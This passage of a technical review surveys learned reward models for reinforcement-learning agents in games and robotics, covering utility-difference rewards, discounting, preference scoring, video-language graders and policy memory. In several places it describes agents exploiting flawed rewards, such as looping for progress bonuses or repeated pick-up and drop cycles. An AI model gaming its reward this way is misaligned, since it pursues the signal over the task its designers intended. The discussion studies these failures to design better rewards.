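The reward model has nearly the same architecture as the agent. A transformer combines the current picture with the text and passes the result to an LSTM. A small network then turns the LSTM's output into the utility.

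The utility needs this memory because it measures cumulative progress over an episode with several instructions, and a frame from the second task doesn't show how the first one went. When the setter moves on to the next instruction, the utility should stay where it was unless the rater marks something at that point. It should then rise again as the agent makes progress on the new instruction.

Abramson and colleagues started the reward model from the imitation agent's weights and also trained it to predict human solvers' actions and to tell whether a picture and a text belonged together. Each of these tasks counted as much in training as the marks did.

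They also created artificial negative examples for about a third of the episodes, either by replacing the instruction with one from another episode or by swapping in an unrelated answer. Without these examples, a model could do fairly well by treating any successful pick-up as progress, whatever the setter had asked for.

### What the rewards add up to

The reward for the step from $t$ to $t+1$ is

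$$r_t = U(x_{0:t+1}) - U(x_{0:t})$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the utilities between the first and the last cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_{0:T}) - U(x_{0:0})$$

Cancellation is useful here, although it also masked wrong step rewards in recurrent reward models. If picking up the duck raises the utility from 0 to 2 and dropping it returns the utility to 0, an agent that does this ten times earns a total of 0. With a reward of 1 for every pick-up, it would earn 10. In a well-known early case of this problem, an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting a bonus for progress on every lap.

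The protection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier utility. This is always true of a utility that depends only on the current state. The Playhouse utility depends on the whole history, so it could rise by 2 at each pick-up and fall by only 1.5 at each drop, and ten rounds would earn a reward of 5. These numbers agree with all the marks. Comparing the moment before the pick-up with the moment after the drop would expose the error, but the training program skips that comparison because a positive and a negative mark lie in between.

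A network will probably give similar utilities to similar-looking scenes, which makes large errors of this kind less likely. Forgetting can also cause errors. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the same value after each of eight button presses, so the later presses would earn no reward.

### The effect of discounting

Abramson and colleagues trained the agent with a discount factor of 0.96, and discounted rewards no longer cancel. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, work out what remains. With $U_t$ as shorthand for $U(x_{0:t})$, the discounted sum is

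$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(U_{t+1}-U_t) = -U_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t+\gamma^{T-1}U_T$$

The agent now benefits from high utility along the way as well as at the end. With $\gamma = 0.96$, it is as if each step gave a reward equal to 4% of the current utility.

If the agent picks up the duck immediately and drops it ten steps later, it earns $2 - 2\times 0.96^{10} = 0.67$ instead of 0. Repeating this every 20 steps forever earns 1.20. But picking the duck up once and keeping it earns 2, so discounting alone doesn't make the loop the best strategy.

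Discounting makes detours less attractive. Suppose the utility stands at 2, and the agent can reach 5 only by first letting it drop to 1, perhaps by taking apart a badly built tower. Without discounting, the detour gains 3 however long it takes. With a discount factor of 0.96, the agent loses 1 now and gains 4 later, which is worthwhile only if the gain comes within 33 steps.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the earlier imitation agent, whose architecture the new one builds on, and gives a rate of 3.75 observations per second. At that rate, 33 steps last about nine seconds. Human players spent an average of 39 seconds on an instruction, and a reward 39 seconds away counts for 0.3% of its full value. The trained agent was probably less short-sighted than these figures suggest, because it continued to learn from recordings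 of people, who do finish long tasks.

#### A correction that needs another reward

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of bonus rewards to bonuses that are not changes in a "potential", a function of the state. In the discounted version, the bonus is $\gamma U_{t+1}-U_t$, where $U_t$ is the potential at step $t$. Its discounted sum is $\gamma^T U_T - U_0$, and the first term vanishes as the episode gets longer. The remaining term, $-U_0$, depends only on the starting state, so adding the bonus to another reward doesn't change which policy is best.

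The change in judged progress is the only reward in the Playhouse. If the agent received only the corrected bonus, every policy would earn almost the same discounted total over a long episode, leaving the agent almost nothing to optimise. The plain difference gives the agent a goal, but it favours quick gains. A discount factor closer to 1 would reduce that bias, though it usually makes learning slower and noisier.

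In addition to the corrected bonus, Tan and colleagues give their robot a reward of 1 when the reward model estimates that the task is at least 95% complete. On three real-robot tasks, the robot succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the correction, success fell to 41.3%, and the agents tended to reach a "good-enough" state and stay there.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result. With the plain difference, an agent at 90% progress gets a reward of 0 for waiting and 0.1 for finishing, so it should finish if that is safe. Risk is the more likely reason, and Tan and colleagues mention it too. If a slip lowers progress by 0.5 and the agent has no time to recover, trying to finish has a higher expected reward than waiting only if it succeeds more than five times in six.

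### Results in the Playhouse

To train the agent by reinforcement learning, Abramson and colleagues recreated the houses as they were at the start of recorded episodes and replayed the human setter's instructions while the agent acted freely. Training therefore needed no people, but a replayed setter can't answer the agent's questions. They started from the imitation agent and continued to train it by imitation alongside the new reward.

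People then tested the agent in live five-minute sessions, giving it an average of 3.5 instructions and judging each attempt. It succeeded in 89% of attempts, which was 93% of the human success rate. That implies humans succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than the one trained by imitation alone and finished its tasks sooner. The 2021 paper reports 75% for the imitation agent, but that figure comes from a separate round of tests.

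Training on the learned reward improved the agent more than using a bigger model did. With 71 million parameters, the agent trained on this reward outperformed an imitation agent with 165 million, both on scripted tasks and in 162 difficult situations taken from human sessions. On the scripted task of putting one object next to another, where imitation had stopped improving, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. Performance improved more on movement tasks than on language tasks.

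The researchers also trained agents directly on programmed rewards for six scripted tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly in the situations from human sessions, so the learned reward evidently included something that the programmed rewards left out.

#### Predicting the marks directly

A simpler reward model would predict the marks themselves. Abramson and colleagues tried one. At each step, it estimates the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, then randomly samples one of these outcomes, giving a reward of 1, −1 or 0. An agent trained on it outperformed the imitation agent but did significantly worse than one trained on utility differences.

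This has several plausible explanations. The direct model has to predict exactly when a rater will click, whereas the utility model only needs to rank the moments before and after the click correctly. Random draws also add noise. And the direct model's rewards don't cancel when the agent undoes an action, unless the model predicts a matching negative mark. The experiment was preliminary and doesn't separate these explanations.

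#### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what its raters have seen, and an agent in training moves away from that behaviour. Abramson and colleagues therefore tested whether a second round of feedback would help on tower-building tasks. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then collected 66,000 episodes with the new agent and repeated the process on the combined data.

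DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for imitation, 57% after the first round, 72% after the second and 61% for human players. An agent trained on human judgements can thus outperform people on at least one task, tower building, where it is easier to recognise a good result than to produce one with the game's controls.

These experiments are good evidence for the method as a whole. None of them compares the utility model with a version that has no memory, so they don't show how much of the method's success comes from reading the history.

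### Why the agent may become short-sighted

Abramson and colleagues worry that raters mark what is easy to judge on the spot. An agent may then avoid an action that raters have often marked as regress, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, the agent may have to push over a box that blocks its way to the duck, but the rating instructions call for a negative mark for knocking over other objects.

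Every mark also counts equally, so the marks can't show that a small mess was worth making. The proposed solution is to collect judgements over longer interactions, but then each episode provides less feedback.

Short-sightedness can also come from the discount factor, which needs a different remedy. If the reward for fetching the duck comes too late to count, better marks won't help, but a higher discount factor may. Raising the discount factor won't help if the utility never recovers from the fallen box. In that case, a rater who understands why the agent moved the box can mark the move as progress, and a utility model with memory could learn to recognize when moving the box is progress.

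The tower experiment provides little evidence about this worry because each correctly placed block is visible progress. A direct test would use tasks where the agent must first undo something that raters consider good.

### Progress rewards for robots

Researchers have since trained robot reward models on very similar judgements. For *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether the robot was progressing, regressing or stagnating between two moments. The "stagnating" label avoids an ambiguity in the Playhouse data, where a missing mark could mean either no change or an oversight. ARM's reward model adds up its predicted changes and uses a separate estimate of task completion to anchor the total.

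On an eight-stage towel-folding task, a robot trained with this reward model succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for plain imitation. But Mao and colleagues used the model to weight each recorded action in imitation learning, and a robot that copies human actions is unlikely to become short-sighted, as one learning by trial and error might.

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that adding up local changes can accumulate errors over a long task. When Tan and colleagues relied only on step-by-step changes, success fell from 85.0% to 70.0%. The Playhouse model avoids this accumulation because it estimates the utility afresh from its memory at every step.

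#### Adding a scale to local marks

The best recent evidence on local marks comes from Nie and colleagues, who used them in reinforcement learning. Their annotators marked stalls, losses of progress and recoveries within robot runs. The rules were stricter than in the Playhouse because a failed grasp counted as a loss of progress only if the robot already had hold of the object. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the training loss pushes the score after the drop below both the scores before the drop and those after the recovery.

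They combined these relations with elapsed-time labels from successful runs. This should help with necessary detours. If every successful run begins by moving a box out of the way, the time labels mark that step as progress, even if it doesn't look like progress.

On four longer simulated tasks, they measured the average success rate over the course of training:

| Training signal for the reward model | Average success |
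|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% |
| Time labels and preferences between whole runs | 19.4% |
| Time labels and local relations | 36.7% |

Training on the same mix of data without the loss for the local relations gave 19.1%, so the gain did not come from the extra recordings. A model trained further on the local relations alone got more of them right than the combined model (58.9% to 54.5%), but its scores varied by only 0.002 within a run, on a scale of 0 to 1, so the differences between successive scores were far too small to guide a robot. The Playhouse loss is probably less prone to this problem because it keeps falling as the gap between two marked moments grows.

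Nie and colleagues gave real robots 30 minutes of training per task. In three precise insertion tasks, the average success rate was 60.0% with their reward, 37.8% with the best competing reward model and 23.3% with only a reward for success. In three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. Their reward combined the corrected bonus with a success reward, so these results don't show how local marks would do as the only reward.

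#### Tasks with many stages

In *ProgressFlip*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with much longer tasks: mixing a whiskey sour in 17 stages and clearing a table in 21. They got their labels from moments when a human operator took over from a failing robot. Within the stage where this happened, they labeled the frames before the takeover as a lack of progress and the frames after it as recovery.

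For ordinary and recovery frames, the model learns to predict how far apart in time two frames are. For failures, it learns only that the change in progress should be negative. Gu and colleagues explain that giving every failure the same negative value would be wrong, because stalling, wandering off and undoing work lose different amounts of progress. The Playhouse marks also have a sign but no size.

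Training weighted recorded actions by the scores and gave extra weight to stages where the robot often failed. The success rate reached 76.7% on the drink task and 90.0% on the table task, compared with 0% and 6.7% for plain imitation. Local progress signals can therefore help with long tasks, though here too the robot learned from recorded actions rather than by trial and error.

A takeover may also reflect an attempt's likely outcome better than a Playhouse mark does. An operator steps in because the attempt seems likely to fail, and can leave the robot alone during a detour that looks likely to work.

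## Reward models built on pretrained agents and video models

A few hundred human judgements can show which behaviour people prefer, but they are rarely enough to train a network to recognise a launch pad or a slipping cup from raw pixels. Most designers of image-based reward models therefore start from a network that already extracts useful features from images. In a game, they can use the agent's own policy, because it learned from many hours of recorded play. Robot researchers mostly use vision-language models trained on pictures, video and text from the internet. Both kinds of network can process many frames at once, but the reward model's score may still not depend on what happened earlier.

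### Features from the game policy

Jelley and colleagues trained their Bleeding Edge policy, a transformer with 103 million parameters, on 9,875 hours of play. At each step, it condenses its 32-frame context window into 1,024 numbers called features, which a small network at the end turns into button presses and joystick positions. The features must be good enough to predict what a person would do next, so they probably contain a lot of information about where the character is and where it is heading.

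After this training, the agent reached one of the three launch pads in 56% of its attempts. Further training on 300 good runs selected from the same recordings, 100 to each pad, raised the figure to 89%. The agent still had no preference among the pads, and the reward model was meant to supply one. It scores a run as follows:

1. It pads the run with black images to 100 steps, or ten seconds.
2. The policy, whose parameters stay frozen, reads the run and outputs its 1,024 features at every step.
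3. A small network reduces each step's features to three numbers.
4. A second small network reads all 300 numbers in order and outputs one score for the run.

Training adjusts only the two small networks, which have about 340,000 parameters between them. The Bradley-Terry formula compares the scores of two whole runs.

The features at each step cover up to three seconds, and the list of 300 numbers covers the whole run with each step in a fixed position, so the score can depend on order and duration. The black images also show when a run ended. The drawback is the list's fixed length, since a five-minute episode would need 3,000 positions instead of 100.

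#### About 100 comparisons

A program, rather than people, produced the labels by ranking the runs. It put runs to the desired pad first, then runs to another pad, then runs that reached no pad, and it ranked faster runs higher within each group. Any two ranked runs make a comparison, so 15 runs give about 100 comparisons, and the full training set of 1,000 runs gives about 500,000.

With about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted the preferred run in over 90% of test pairs, and with 500,000 it was almost always right. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour. But a person would make mistakes and apply the ranking less consistently, so 100 human comparisons would probably give a somewhat less accurate model.

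As a control, Jelley and colleagues replaced the policy's features with a fixed random mixture of each frame's pixels. The resulting reward models were less accurate at every number of comparisons, and their accuracy varied widely between training runs. For the right-hand pad, their accuracy fell to about 20% with more data, while guessing would give 50%. They suspect these models learned to favour short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began.

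The control shows that the pretrained features help, but it changes two things at once. The policy's features come from a trained image encoder and summarise 32 frames, while the random mixture has neither advantage. Giving the small networks the trained encoder's output for single frames would separate the two effects. The task is also an easy test of memory. The last frames of a run probably show which pad the character reached, so only the ranking by speed clearly needs earlier frames.

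### One score for a whole run

The reward model gives a single score per run, so it doesn't have to divide the credit among the steps. It therefore can't have the problem that affected the recurrent reward models, in which different step rewards add up to the same total. It can also score the run after it ends, using everything that happened.

The policy then has to learn from that one number. Jelley and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes every action in a run more likely in proportion to the run's score:

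$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat r(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{t-31},\dots,o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's trainable parameters, and $\hat r(\tau)$ is the score of run $\tau$, scaled between 0 and 1. The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action $a_t$ more likely.

Suppose the character takes eight seconds to reach the right pad and spends two of them running into a wall. If the run scores 0.9, the update encourages the 20 actions at the wall as strongly as the other 60. Runs with detours take longer and score a little lower, so the agent learns to avoid the wall over many runs. But the difference in score is small compared with the random variation between runs. Training took 9,600 runs, about a day of real-time play, for a task that takes ten seconds. In a five-minute episode, each score would apply to 30 times as many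 actions.

Every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, was accurate enough for the agent to reach the left pad consistently. The more accurate ones generally worked better. The success rate for the right pad was only about 40% after a day, but the reward model probably wasn't the cause. Half of the episodes started on the right-hand side of the island, and from there the agent almost never ran to the right pad, so it rarely had a success to learn from.

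Jelley and colleagues solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20% of training runs that the reward model scored highest. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to reach the right pad consistently in the same number of runs. Ranking complete runs and copying the best ones avoids much of the noise in REINFORCE, but works only if the good behaviour already occurs in the data.

A reward model that shares the policy's features cannot use details those features omit, and they may omit details that rarely affect a player's next action. Abramson and colleagues also started their Playhouse reward model from the agent's weights, but they continued to train it, so it could learn to represent details that the agent had ignored.

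Robot researchers use policy features too, mainly to detect failures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, which attaches a small network to a frozen robot policy to convert the policy's features into a running failure score. Such features can indicate a failure before it is visible in the scene, but each new policy needs its own detector.

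### Video-language reward models

A vision-language model given an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder" can score behaviour without any recordings of the particular game or robot. Liang, Lin and colleagues review 114 robotic reward methods, nearly all built on such models or on networks that match images to text. They sort the methods by what the output means: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which behaviour is better, how much time or return remains, or a combination of these.

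The input format limits how much history can affect a reward model's score. Other researchers have tested or built on two recent systems, RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) and Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with five others from the survey.

| System | Input, besides the instruction | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | one image | how well the image matches the instruction | none beyond the pretrained model |
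| Robo-Dopamine | a "before" and an "after" image, plus start and goal images | signed change in progress | keyframes marked by people, and automatically generated pairs |
| Robometer | eight frames | progress and success at each frame; for two videos, also which is better | over a million robot and human recordings |
| RoboReward | video of the episode | a grade from 1 to 5 | 45,000 scored episodes |
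| GVL | frames in shuffled order | percentage complete for each frame | none beyond the pretrained model |
| TOPReward | video | probability of answering "true" when asked whether the task is complete | none beyond the pretrained model |
| R²VLM | video and a record of earlier reasoning | percentage complete, with a written explanation | examples of long tasks, then reinforcement learning |

Only R²VLM carries a running memory from one query to the next. The others rely entirely on the images in the current query.

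#### RoboReward

Lee and colleagues had to create most of their failed episodes, because public robot datasets consist largely of successes. One method kept the video but changed the instruction, so that a robot that had picked up a cup appeared to have failed to pick up a spoon. The other cut a successful video short before the task was finished. The two methods produced 54,135 additional examples. The two versions of RoboReward, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth among 22 models on a test of 2,831 episodes.

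They chose a five-point grade after trying alternatives in three simulated tasks. Robots learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure, and a continuous scale was no better than five grades. The reward model's accuracy correlated strongly (0.83) with the trained robot's success. That correlation was measured across training stages of the same kind of model, so it may not hold between models with different inputs or outputs.

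RoboReward reads the video of the whole episode, but its instructions, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), are to judge only the final state. A robot that spills a drink, wipes it up and refills the glass should therefore get a 5. The earlier frames can still help the model work out the final state, for example by showing whether the cup on the table is the one that started in the cupboard. A designer who wants to penalise the spill needs a different reward model.

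RoboReward's single grade per episode also makes learning harder, much as in Bleeding Edge. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) compares reward models on a simulated microwave-opening task. RoboReward trained a better policy than a plain success reward did, but a worse one than every method that gave a reward at each step.

#### Robometer

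Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues designed Robometer to give a reward at each step. They insert an extra learned input after each of the eight frames the model reads. The output at that position can draw on the current and earlier frames but not later ones, and two small networks use it to predict progress and success. To label a long recording, the program reruns the model at every step on eight frames spaced evenly from the start of the episode to the current moment.

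The model trains on successful demonstrations, with progress labels that rise evenly from 0 to 1. For failed runs, whose progress is hard to label, it only has to predict that a successful run is better. It also learns from videos that the researchers partly reversed, with labels that fall during the reversed part. When it compares two runs, both have exactly eight frames so that it can't use length as a sign of quality. In Bleeding Edge, by contrast, the labels partly rewarded length.

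These signals made a large difference when the number of frames was held constant. The researchers measured how well the model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs from unfamiliar scenes, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. Progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed runs in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

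On a real robot arm, training with Robometer increased the success rate from 20% to 85% (17 of 20 test runs), compared with 55% (11 of 20) for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. Part of Robometer's advantage comes from its larger dataset. When the researchers trained it on RoboReward's data, its ordering score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward.

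### Frame subsampling

A five-minute episode at ten frames per second has 3,000 frames. Most vision-language models would be slow or inaccurate with so many images, so the program calling the model usually passes it a small, evenly spaced selection. Sixteen frames that include the first and the last are 20 seconds apart. If the gap between selected frames is $g$ seconds, an event lasting $d$ seconds has a chance of about $d/g$ of appearing in at least one of them, and it is certain to appear if it lasts longer than the gap.

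| Frames from a five-minute episode | Gap | Chance of catching a one-second event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 s | 1.3% |
| 8 | 43 s | 2.3% |
| 16 | 20 s | 5% |
| 64 | 4.8 s | 21% |

*FLORA* (2026) describes how frames are sampled for another model that grades robot episodes from 1 to 5. The model takes ten frames per second, up to 64 in total. A six-second run stays under that limit, but in a five-minute run the frames are almost five seconds apart.

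Many missed events do no harm because they leave a trace. If a robot drops a cup, later frames show the cup on the floor. Other events leave no trace, such as briefly pressing a button or picking up a key that then disappears into the character's inventory.

Rescoring the episode at every step adds another problem, because the selected frames change as the episode grows. Suppose a character picks up the key between seconds 20 and 21, and a model reads eight evenly spaced frames each time. At second 70, the frames are 10 seconds apart and one of them shows the key. At second 77, they are 11 seconds apart, starting at 0, 11 and 22, and none shows it. At second 140, they are 20 seconds apart and one shows the key again. After second 147, none shows it, because every frame except the first comes after the pickup.

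A designer who rewards increases in the score could therefore reward the same pickup several times and penalise the agent in between. The model also cannot indicate that it missed something, and none of the 27 models that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested can indicate that the images are insufficient for a judgement.

Most of these models are intended for much shorter recordings. The typical video in the survey's tests lasts about 15 seconds, so eight frames are only about two seconds apart. For a longer job, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had a vision-language model split the instruction into stages and used Robometer's success output to determine when to move to the next one. This raised a robot's success rate on a two-stage task from 20% to 70%. Starting a new video at each stage would also keep the frames close together, but the program would need to store any information from earlier stages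 that still matters.

### Measured effects of more frames

More frames should make it easier to notice brief events, but they also give the model more irrelevant material to process. Gumbsch and colleagues ran the only direct test here with trained robot policies. In two simulated tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box, an unmodified vision-language model judged each 100-step episode a success or a failure. Robots learned better from its judgements when it was given five evenly spaced frames than when it was given the full video or only the last frame. The researchers think long inputs made the episodes harder to judge. A model trained specifically on long videos might not have this problem, and both tasks have a result that is visible at the end.

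They also rewrote the model's instructions automatically, using three successful demonstrations per task to find and correct its mistakes. In a can-sorting task, the model judged 26% of unfinished attempts successful with the original instruction. The rewritten instruction reduced this to 0%, although the model then missed 31% of the real successes. Robots trained with the new instructions did much better. Most of these instructions direct the model to judge the final frame, and several tell it to ignore earlier motion. This works for putting a can in a bin, but in the Key task it would remove the information that the reward depends on.

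Other measurements concern accuracy, mostly outside robot training:

- For judging AI-generated robot videos, *RoboJudge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the reference scores at two, four and eight frames per second. A smaller model improved from 0.36 to 0.40 between two and four, and gained nothing at eight.
- On general tests of video understanding, *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) found large gains for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the model underlying the larger RoboReward, between 8 and 32 frames. At 64 frames the scores levelled off or fell slightly.
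- *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reward model to train a video generator. Raising the reward model's input from 5 to 30 frames improved the generator's overall score from 53.5 to 55.7. The physics score rose from 43.6 to 52.1, but the commonsense score fell from 65.5 to 61.4.

The physics result makes sense, since five frames rarely show whether an object fell or bounced correctly. In the same study, asking the reward model three questions about each video instead of one raised the overall score from 51.3 to 55.7, a larger gain than the additional frames gave. Frame count alone is also a poor guide for choosing a model. In *IsoVRBench*, models that sampled more frames from a five-second clip were not consistently better at detecting shuffled or frozen frames.

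#### Frame order and pairs

GVL shuffles the frames of a robot video before asking a vision-language model to estimate the percentage of the task completed at each frame. If the model saw the frames in order, it could give each a higher percentage than the last, which is usually right for successful demonstrations. Shuffling forces the model to judge what each frame shows, but it also hides the direction of motion and the order of events.

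Liang, Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with three kinds of input. They had marked each second of real robot recordings in which the task moved forward or backward, for instance because the robot dropped an object. They then checked which setbacks the model's scores reflected.

| Input | Share of setbacks detected | Share of reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| All frames, shuffled | 42% | 17% |
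| All frames, in order | 20% | 69% |
| Two neighbouring frames at a time | 38% | 29% |

With the frames in order, the model missed most setbacks but was usually right when it reported one. With pairs of frames, it caught more setbacks but its reports were less reliable. The two formats also differed in the wording of the request and the form of the answer, so order doesn't explain all of the difference in results. Still, a designer who switches formats effectively gets a different reward model. The obvious next experiment is to show the model a pair of neighbouring frames together with a summary of the whole video.

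### Good rankings, unreliable step rewards

In the same tests, Robometer and RoboReward were much better at judging finished runs than at rewarding them step by step. When Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the top tenth of runs by each model's final score, all of Robometer's selections were complete successes, compared with 93% of RoboReward's and 47% of a random selection. But Robometer's score fell during only 26% of the setbacks within runs, and RoboReward's during only 4%. RoboReward's score usually didn't change at all, because its five grades are so coarse.

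Training on robot data isn't always necessary to rank runs well. In each of 28 tasks, researchers picked the run that a model gave the highest final score. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model, the chosen run was the most complete 85% of the time. With TOPReward, the figure was 38%, slightly below the 44% expected from a random choice.

The step rewards may be poor partly because many models learn progress from successful demonstrations, in which progress increases with time. A common test has the same weakness, since it checks whether scores rise during a successful video, and elapsed time alone would get a perfect result. On runs with setbacks or an incomplete ending, Robometer's scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the true state of the task in 75% of cases. But the two correlations usually differed only slightly, so this is weaker evidence than the missed setbacks.

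Models did particularly badly when a robot moved the wrong object, used the wrong destination or skipped a required earlier step. On these recordings, 19 of 26 models were worse at telling forward from backward steps than a rule that always answers "forward", with both directions weighted equally. General models that read the frames in order detected at most 6% of the setbacks that followed a placement in the wrong spot. Such a placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

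Of these cases, skipping a required step is the most similar to reaching the treasure without the key. For tasks with required steps, it currently seems safer to use a video-language model to rank finished runs than to reward every step by the change in the model's score. Jelley and colleagues ranked finished runs with their own reward model before reinforcement learning.

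## What the policy must remember

Even a perfect reward model can train a bad policy if the reward depends on events that the policy has no record of. The same action on the same input then earns different rewards, as in the Key task when the policy reads only the agent's position.

### Two histories, one input

Suppose that the agent reaches a fork at step 40 of a 100-step episode. In half of the episodes it already has the key. One path leads to the treasure in 10 steps, and the other passes through the key zone and takes 30. The remaining steps on the treasure give these returns:

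| Route from the fork | With the key | Without the key | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the treasure | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Through the key zone | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A policy that reads only the position has one value estimate for each route, averaged over the two histories. It takes the detour every time and earns 30. With one more bit of input, it could go straight when it has the key and take the detour when it doesn't, for an average of 40. A better reward model can't close this gap, because the rewards in the table are already correct.

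The averages also change during training. If the agent starts arriving with the key in 70% of episodes, the straight route is worth 35 on average and becomes the better choice, although the fork itself is the same.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy without memory can have regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes, even if its actions can depend on the step number. Regret is the total return lost compared with the best policy, which here may use memory. At the fork, the loss is 10 per episode, or 10,000 after a thousand episodes, and more training doesn't reduce the loss per episode.

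#### One-step updates make it worse

The damage also depends on how the algorithm estimates values. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses a maze in which the agent starts on a blue or a red square, walks down a corridor of identical squares, and must turn up or down at the end depending on the starting colour. Suppose the policy always turns up, which earns a reward of 1 after a blue start and 0 after a red one.

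Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns of complete episodes, so it correctly gives the blue square a value of 1 and the red square 0. One-step temporal-difference learning instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next square. Every corridor square has an estimate of 0.5, so both starting squares get 0.5 too.

In the Key task, one-step learning would give the agent little credit for picking up the key, because the position just outside the key zone has the same value whether or not the agent has the key. As a result, learning can miss a solution that needs no memory. In Early and colleagues' version, the treasure lies directly above the key zone, so a policy could walk to the key zone from either side and then go straight up.

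Disagreement between the two kinds of estimate is also a sign that the policy lacks memory. Allen and colleagues prove that the estimates always agree when the input has the Markov property, and that they disagree for almost every policy in a broad class of problems where it doesn't. Exceptions include a parity puzzle in which the estimates agree for every policy even though the observations leave out part of the state. In their experiments, recurrent agents trained to reduce the disagreement often did much better than agents with a single value network, and never did worse.

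### Ways to supply the memory

The simplest remedy is to give the policy the reward model's hidden state, which adds two numbers to the input in Early and colleagues' experiments. The policy then has the same record of the past as the reward model, including any mistakes in it. If the hidden state drifts from "no key" to "key", the policy can at least predict the undeserved reward.

If the policy takes the reward model's hidden state as input, the reward model has to keep running after training. An LSTM's updates also depend on its cell state, so the policy strictly needs both the hidden state and the cell state to predict future rewards. And the hidden state, like a minimal reward machine, may omit information the policy needs, such as whether the agent can open a locked door.

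A policy with its own recurrent network or transformer can learn to remember what it needs from earlier observations, and it can run without the reward model. But learning what to remember from rewards alone takes more data and computation. The Playhouse agent has this kind of memory, and it also learned from recordings of people, which probably made the memory easier to train.

Giving the policy the same context window as the reward model avoids having to learn a compact summary. If the reward depends on the last 100 states and actions, the policy needs the current state and the 99 states and actions before it. Without the past actions, the policy would still lack some of the information that the reward depends on. The policy must then process a long input before every action, which may be too slow for a robot. A designer can instead shorten the reward model's window, but then the reward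 model can't use the earlier events either.

### When the mismatch does no harm

The policy doesn't need the reward model's memory if the best action is the same for every history that leads to the policy's current input. In Bleeding Edge, the score depended partly on the total time, but the policy didn't need to know how much time had passed, because running to the pad as fast as possible was always best.

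The mismatch is also harmless if the input reveals the relevant past, or if the policy reaches each input through only one kind of history. For example, an agent that always collects the key before it reaches the fork doesn't need a bit recording whether it did. It may need that bit if exploration, or a person moving the robot, can bring it to the fork without the key.

A mismatch makes learning noisier even when it doesn't change the best action. If the straight route were worth 50 or 20 depending on the history, and the detour 30 or 10, going straight would always be better. But a few unlucky samples could still make the detour look better.

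### Agents with the learned, true or no hidden state

To test the first remedy, Early and colleagues placed a program between the environment and the agent. After each step, the program updated the LSTM, appended its hidden state to the agent's input and supplied the learned reward. The researchers compared these agents with agents that received the true reward and either the true hidden state or no hidden state, and scored every agent by the true reward.

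Agents in the four navigation tasks trained for 400 episodes with a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm with one-step updates. In Lunar Lander, they trained for 800 episodes with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous controls.

The agents without a hidden state did poorly, although their rewards were exactly right. In Timer, for example, an agent that enters the treasure zone at step 11 and stays there loses 40 and then gains 50, for a total of 10. An agent that can tell the time enters at step 51 and earns 50.

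The LSTM with the skip connection trained the best agents of the three LSTM designs. These agents generally performed nearly as well as the agents with the true reward and hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander.

On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTMs learned to rest on the pad and collect the full 49 points. Only agents trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to take off again and hover. They earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while agents with the other two models almost never earned any. The skip-connection agents also outperformed the agents with the true reward and hidden state on every part of the reward, most clearly on hovering.

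Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state is easier for a policy to use and that some errors in the learned reward help the agent. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agents with the learned hidden state also received the learned reward. Training agents with the learned hidden state on the true reward would separate the two explanations.

The reason may be more mundane and lie in the scale of the inputs. The true hidden state counts up to 100 in Timer and up to 50 in Lunar Lander, while in the other three tasks it never exceeds 1. An LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. Neural networks often learn badly when one input is much larger than the others, so if the researchers appended the raw counts, the true state was at a disadvantage in exactly the two tasks where it did worse. On Lunar Lander, the reward model also had a head start, since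 it had learned from thousands of episodes by agents trained on the true reward.

### The Preference Transformer with a history-fed policy

Kim and colleagues got the opposite result when they added history to the input of their policy and value functions. The averages with human labels fell for both of their history-reading reward models:

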